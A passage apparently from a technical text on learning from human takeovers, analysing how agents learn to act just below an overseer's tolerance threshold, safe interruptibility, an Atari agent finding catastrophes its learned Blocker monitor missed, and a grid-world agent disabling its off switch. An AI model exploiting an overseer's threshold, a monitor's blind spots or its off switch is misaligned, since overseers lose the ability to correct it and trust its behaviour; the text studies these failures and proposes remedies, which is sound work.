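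The results for the progress rule also may not generalize. Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted a single window and threshold to all the participants and tasks together so that the rule would transfer to new tasks, but the prediction test doesn't show that it does. The estimates look precise because they are based on 200,000 steps, but those steps come from only eight people, so the estimates may not hold for a new overseer.

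### Ranking learning algorithms

A simulated overseer can be useful even if it predicts individual takeovers poorly, as long as researchers reach the same conclusions with it as with real people. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this with the 48 runs in which four people supervised six learning algorithms on the block and can tasks. The algorithms were Q-OIL, Q-OIL without its copying incentive, a method with the incentive but no bonus, HG-DAgger, RLIF, and HIL, which adds the corrections to the robot's stored experience.

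They then repeated the experiment with three simulated overseers. One followed the progress rule, one responded to the value of single actions, and one took over at random at the same rate as humans. All three made their corrections with a half-trained agent that succeeded 50% to 70% of the time, so the experiment compared when they took over rather than how well they steered.

Each overseer produced a ranking of the six algorithms by final success rate. Spearman's rank correlation compares two such rankings:

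ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank)/(n(n² − 1))

The Spearman correlation between two rankings of six items is 1 if they are identical and 0.94 if they differ only by a swap of two neighbours. Of the three simulated takeover rules, only the progress rule exactly reproduced the ranking obtained with people. HIL did better under random takeovers than with people, and takeovers based on single actions favoured HG-DAgger. A laboratory that relied on the usual simulated overseer might have picked the wrong method.

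A perfect score is weaker evidence with six algorithms than with sixty, although two unrelated rankings of six would match only once in 720 times. HIL and RLIF both failed to learn within the time allowed, so their order at the bottom of the human ranking may depend on very small differences. Both tasks were also among the three used to fit the progress rule. The test would be more informative on a task that wasn't used to fit the rule, with enough human runs to measure how much the human ranking varies.

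The ranking test doesn't replace the prediction test. Research on web search has a similar problem because it often uses programs to simulate people who click on results. *SimEval-IR* (2026) measured how closely such programs resembled real users and how well their rankings of ten search systems agreed with human judgments of relevance. Across two datasets, the best measure of resemblance had only a moderate correlation, 0.43, with ranking quality. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which compares simulated with real users of AI assistants, checks agreement for single conversations, groups of similar conversations and whole assistants. An overseer model could be checked in the same way for each step, drive and algorithm.

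#### When the agent leaves the recorded path

A recorded takeover can't simply be replayed against a new agent. If the retrained cart goes wide at the corner, whatever led to the takeover logged at step 20 no longer happens. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, face this problem in 89 recorded sessions between people and coding agents, 24 of them from *SWE-chat*. They use a language model to play the user, guided by a summary of what the real user wanted, what would satisfy them and what prompted each request.

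The first test checked whether the simulated user wrote the same replies as the real user. The second checked whether it adapted to the agent's behaviour, using one agent instructed to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and another instructed to avoid them. If the simulated user is faithful, the agent instructed to avoid those actions should complete more of the work with fewer messages from the user.

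A rival method, which follows a script of the real user's messages, reproduced replies nearly as well as Kim and colleagues' method, with a similarity of 51 out of 100 against 53. But the agent that avoided the objectionable actions won only 56% of its comparisons under the script, which is indistinguishable from chance, and 66% under Kim and colleagues' method. When the new agent did something unrecorded, the script usually had no suitable message, and the simulated user told the agent to carry on. Language models chose the objectionable actions and judged the results, so their errors also affect these figures.

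The cart's modeller can repeat this test by running one cart that cuts corners and another that avoids them, and checking that the simulated overseer takes over from the second less often. A cart that avoids the corner by crossing a car park absent from the log is a harder case, because the simulated overseer then depends on values that have never been tested against a takeover.

Kim and colleagues also ranked five language models as coding agents, and the best model depended on how the users worked, for example whether they gave all the details at the start or added requests later. The ranking of the six learning algorithms may likewise depend on the overseer, but a single progress rule fitted to eight people can't show whether it would differ between a strict overseer and a lenient one.

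## Agents that learn the threshold and act just inside it

Training on takeovers changes the behaviour that the overseer was judging. A cart trained this way stops cutting the corner, but takeovers give it no incentive to drive better than it must to avoid them. If it also has another incentive to drive differently, its highest-reward policy is to go about as far as the overseer allows.

### The agent's best gap

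Suppose the cart earns a bonus for fast deliveries and can take the corner at any speed and angle, so the value gap can be anything from 0 to 2.5. The cart earns one unit of bonus for each unit of gap and loses L for each takeover.

Under the hard rule with B = 1.5, the bonus grows without penalty up to a gap of 1.5, beyond which the cart loses L. The best gap is therefore exactly B, as long as L is more than 1.0, the most the cart could gain by going further.

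Under the noisy rule, the cart's average payoff per step is

g − L × Φ((g − B)/σ)

The cart does best where a slightly larger gap would add as much to the expected cost of takeovers as to the bonus. Writing n(z) for the height of the normal curve at z, that happens where

n((g − B)/σ) = σ/L

With L = 5 and σ = 0.5, the curve's height has to be 0.1. It reaches that height 1.66 standard deviations below its centre, so the best gap is 1.5 − 1.66 × 0.5 = 0.67.

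| Cost of a takeover, L | Noise scale, σ | Best gap | Takeovers in 100 steps | Value lost in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4.8 | 67 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.9 | 32 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 2.1 | 99 |
| 5 | 0 (hard rule) | 1.50 | 0 | 150 |

A higher cost keeps the cart further from the threshold. The cart goes closer when the overseer is more consistent, because takeovers become likely only nearer the threshold. The last row of the table shows the worst driving, although its overseer never makes a mistake and never has to take over.

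A very small penalty has no effect. With σ = 0.5 and L below about 1.25, the extra bonus always outweighs the extra risk, so the cart cuts the corner. The formula lets the cart keep its bonus when the overseer takes over. If a takeover removed the bonus as well as imposing the penalty L = 5, the cart's best gap would be 0.62 instead of 0.67.

With only the four original options, the cart would keep steady under the noisy overseer and go fast under the hard rule.

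The pull can also come from something other than a bonus. In RIFT, the method of Pronovost and colleagues, it comes from the agent's earlier policy, and 1/ω corresponds to L. RLIF has no task reward to pull the agent anywhere, so its lunar lander could avoid every stop by never landing. But the version of RLIF that Pronovost and colleagues analyse rewards the agent for varying its actions, and they prove that putting too much weight on variety can increase the takeover rate.

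### How tolerated losses add up

If the cart drives for 100 steps, or 50 seconds, with a gap of 0.67 at each step, it loses 67 units of value, as much as it would lose by cutting the corner 27 times. The overseer would take over in about 26 of those 27 cuts, but takes over about five times during the 100 steps.

The loss is smaller after discounting but still large. With γ = 0.9, a gap of 0.67 at every step adds up to 6.7, about three-quarters of the 9.0 that the drive from the corner onwards would be worth if the overseer drove.

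The overseer has applied their own tolerance correctly at almost every step. They accept an occasional loss of 0.67 but would object to losing that much regularly, and the threshold rule can't represent that difference. An overseer who keeps a running total doesn't necessarily do better. In the earlier example, that overseer subtracts 1.0 from the gap at every step, so a steady gap of 0.67 never adds to the total.

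The overseer's tolerance, B, may also rise, because people watching for rare failures tend to become more lenient. In the formula, the best gap rises by the same amount as B. If the cart's good record leads the overseer to accept a gap of 2.0 instead of 1.5, further training would move the cart's gap from 0.67 to 1.17.

### How a takeover enters the learning objective

The calculation assumes that the agent's learning algorithm counts the reward lost to takeovers. Some algorithms ignore that loss, which researchers have studied as a safety property. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying one in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the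 robot learns to stay in and sort, although its designers wanted the boxes brought in.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) calls an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. The paper treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy rather than an event in its environment. The agent must still try every action often enough to learn its value, so the probability that it obeys an interruption starts below 1 and rises towards 1.

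Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Suppose the cart is approaching a corner where its best action is worth 10 to it. The overseer takes control half the time and drives in a way worth only 6.

- Q-learning updates the value of the approach using the best next action, which gives 0.9 × 10 = 9.0.
- Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the action that actually followed, which gives 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 on average.

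If a detour is worth 8, the Sarsa cart takes it to avoid the overseer, while the Q-learning cart keeps coming to the corner. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. They repair Sarsa by drawing the next action in the update from the agent's own policy, even when someone else was in control. The proofs apply to small environments where the agent visits everything repeatedly, but not to neural networks.

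*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any rule that changes an agent's actions, including rules that inspect the whole policy. It shows that how an algorithm responds to these changes depends on the objective it satisfies in the long run. An algorithm that searches directly for the policy with the highest total reward accounts fully for the modifications. Q-learning ignores them and learns the policy that would be best without them. Sarsa in its usual form accounts for modifications at later steps but not at the present one.

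We can use the cart to see how each objective affects the gap. In this example, the overseer has B = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, and the cart earns no bonus on a step when they take over.

| What the cart's learning counts | Best gap | Steps with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about takeovers | 2.5 | 98% |
| The lost bonus | 1.17 | 25% |
| The lost bonus and a penalty of 5 | 0.62 | 4% |

In the second row there is no penalty, but the cart still settles below the tolerance because it loses the bonus when the overseer takes over. In the first row nothing pulls the cart towards the threshold, but it tries to cut every corner for as long as it runs. Safe interruptibility keeps an agent from adapting to its overseer, but the overseer then has to keep intervening unless someone corrects the reward.

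Langlois and Everitt tested this trade-off with an agent that could do a task in simulation or in reality. The reward was flawed in both places, so exploiting the flaw earned one more point than doing the task properly. When the agent chose reality, a supervisor first simulated its policy and aborted the real run if the policy exploited the flaw in simulation.

| Learning method | Learned behaviour | Reward |
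|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | chooses reality, exploits the flaw, supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Sarsa, usual form | chooses simulation, exploits the flaw | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | does the task properly in simulation, exploits the flaw in reality | 3 |
| (For comparison) | does the task properly in reality | 2 |

Each method learned the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable despite its low reward, because its failures make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor. Evolution strategies, which search for policies using only total reward, are also relevant to whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible, a question Orseau and Armstrong left open.

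Ignoring modifications can be the wrong response too. In a small grid world where the agent could disable its own off switch, Q-learning left the switch alone and evolution strategies disabled it. In another grid world, drinking whisky gave a small reward and then made the agent's actions random. Q-learning drank it and evolution strategies avoided it. Designers can get good behaviour in both cases by choosing which changes the algorithm treats as part of the environment.

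Safe interruptibility doesn't protect against a takeover penalty. An overseer's override doesn't change the values Q-learning learns, but a negative reward recorded against the agent's own action is part of the task, and Q-learning avoids it like any other loss. The boundary calculation therefore applies directly to methods that penalise takeovers, such as RLIF. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), on uncrewed aircraft, still treats action modification as the closest formal description of temporary overrides.

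### Good enough by design, by drift or by prediction

An agent may drive near the threshold because the loss its designers chose requires nothing better. Under EIL, for example, the loss does not push a cart to improve once its scores satisfy every constraint. The loss alone explains this behaviour, and the designers can change the behaviour by changing the loss.

An agent drifts only if its reward conflicts with the overseer's wishes and it trains long enough to stumble on what the overseer lets through. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports this drift in Atari games. A person watched a new agent for about four and a half hours, blocked its catastrophic actions and gave it a penalty for each. A network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and oversaw the rest of the training.

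In the game Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe. But an agent that died at the right moment could replay part of that level and score more than it would on the next one. An early Blocker kept deaths rare until about 16 million frames into training. The agent then found a way of dying that the Blocker didn't recognise, and deaths rose almost to the rate of an agent with no oversight. They describe this as a random search for the Blocker's errors. After they spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels and retrained the Blocker, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

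In Pong, where the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, the Blocker stopped every attempt, even by an agent previously trained with rewards for going there. The Pong catastrophe was also much easier to recognise, so comparing the two games doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's incentive. The games show that an agent can reach the limits of its overseer's ability without any model of the overseer.

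An agent that models the overseer could estimate B and σ and choose its gap from the start. The model itself is harmless, since it can serve other purposes. Guo and colleagues, for example, used their predictions of takeovers to decide when a web agent should ask for help. The risk depends on whether the agent's objective rewards it for predicting the overseer accurately or for doing more without triggering a takeover.

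Behaviour alone is weak evidence that an agent models its overseer. In the simulation experiment, evolution strategies produced policies that behaved as if they had such a model, but the method only kept the policies that scored well. Changing the overseer is a better test. Under a strict overseer with B = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the cart's best gap at L = 5 is 0. When the strict overseer arrives, a cart that is good enough by design drives as before, and so does a cart that drifted, until it trains on the new takeovers. A cart that models its overseers changes its gap as soon as it can tell who is watching. The test fails if the cart trained with both overseers and could tell them apart, because drift can then produce a separate habit for each.

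In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent and a simulated overseer learn together, the agent when to ask and the overseer when to check. In all ten runs, the agent asked at least 97.9% of the time in risky states, and the overseer checked at least 98% of the time. In safe states, both rates fell from between 40% and 50% to below 10%, because each check carried a penalty and brought no benefit. Asking and checking mainly in risky states is good as long as the states that look safe are safe, but the harm from a steady gap of 0.67 occurs in states that look safe.

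### Signs in a log

The most direct sign that an agent is acting just inside the threshold is a cluster of gaps a little below B, with few near zero and few above B. An engineer can't detect this cluster from takeovers alone and needs an independent estimate of the gaps, for instance from people who compare pairs of actions.

Value lost and takeovers may also move in opposite directions. The earlier log of 1,000 steps had about 71 takeovers and a total value loss of 365. If training moves the cart to a gap of 0.67 at every step, takeovers fall to 48 and the loss rises to 668. A team that tracked only the takeover rate would report an improvement of a third, even though more value was lost.

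Another sign is a takeover rate that is the same everywhere. At the best gap, the probability of a takeover depends only on σ/L, so it is the same whether the overseer is strict or lenient about a particular place. If the bonus grows with the gap at the same rate everywhere, the cart is taken over on about 5% of steps, both at corners and on empty streets. An agent that had learned what the overseer wanted would have almost no takeovers on the easy stretches. More training wouldn't lower the 5%, because the cart is already at the best gap for its objective.

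Each of these has innocent explanations. The cart may have copied a person who drives at that gap, or the street may offer only a few options, one of which lies just below B. Comparing the log with one from before the cart was trained on takeovers helps, because a cluster that already existed then can't be a response to them.

The engineer should also estimate B from the earlier log. Once the agent always drives at the same gap, the log contains only one takeover rate, and a rate of 4.8% fits any overseer whose tolerance is 1.66σ above that gap. For example, the engineer can't use the later log to tell a tolerance of 1.5 with σ = 0.5 from a tolerance of 1.08 with σ = 0.25.

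### Remedies and their costs

The table of best gaps suggests raising L. Saunders and colleagues tried a version of this, with a penalty for catastrophes larger than anything the agent could win in the rest of the game. Without a Blocker, their Pong agent still occasionally entered the forbidden zone. They traced this to forgetting, because an agent that avoids a mistake stops seeing examples of the penalty, and further learning overwrites what it learned. When they turned off learning and made the agent's choices deterministic, it stopped entering the zone. A large penalty also magnifies the effect of the overseer's needless takeovers. If 2% of steps bring a takeover whatever the cart does, L = 100 lowers its reward by an average of 2 per step, and it may learn to avoid streets where someone is watching closely.

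Someone can instead grade a random sample of silent steps by how far each fell short of what they would have done. If the grades have a standard deviation of 0.5, 400 of them give the average gap to within about 0.05. In Pong, a person took about 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, and at that speed 400 grades would take about five minutes. Judging the size of a gap takes longer, but at ten seconds each, 400 grades would take little more than an hour.

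Random grading takes little human time because the losses it is meant to detect are common, but it is a poor way to find rare disasters. Saunders and colleagues calculate that if only one observation in 100,000 had been a catastrophe, collecting the 120 examples they needed for Pong would have taken 110 days of a person's time. Takeovers are better for finding rare disasters and worse for detecting common losses, so the two kinds of evidence work well together.

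Reviewers have to grade a random sample of steps, and the sample size has to be fixed in advance. If they grade only the corners of a route, they learn nothing about the rest of it. An overseer under pressure to save effort will also drop the checks in safe-looking states first, as the one in *The Oversight Game* did. Reviewers may disagree, as Modgil's three readers did, so an engineer should have two people grade some of the same steps.

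Grades measure the problem, but they don't change the agent's behaviour until they enter its reward. If reviewers grade 2% of steps and the cart loses 25 times the gap on each graded step, the average penalty is 0.5 per unit of gap, and the cart's best gap falls from 0.67 to 0.48. With a multiplier of 50, the penalty cancels the whole bonus and the best gap is 0. But such rare, very large penalties make learning slow and unstable.

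Penalising an estimate of the gap at every step avoids those rare shocks but needs a model of the overseer's values for both actions. Takeover records give those values only in units of σ, and the agent will learn to exploit the model's errors, as happened with the Blocker. If the model underestimates every gap by 30%, a penalty meant to cancel the bonus cancels only 70% of it, and the cart settles at 0.36. People therefore have to keep correcting the model while the agent trains. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a robot-learning method, trains an intervention agent alongside the robot's policy and keeps a human as a backstop, so the overseer can at least change as the robot does.

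*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, and that deploying organisations set intervention thresholds according to their risk tolerance. Building the override outside the loop protects the stop button, and choosing the threshold sets B, but an agent with a reason to deviate will settle below B whatever its value.

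A task reward that matches the overseer's judgement about speed and safety removes the cart's reason to increase the gap. Teegavarapu and colleagues rely on such a reward in Q-OIL. However, somebody has to write the reward correctly. The cart's delivery bonus and the score in Road Runner were also task rewards.
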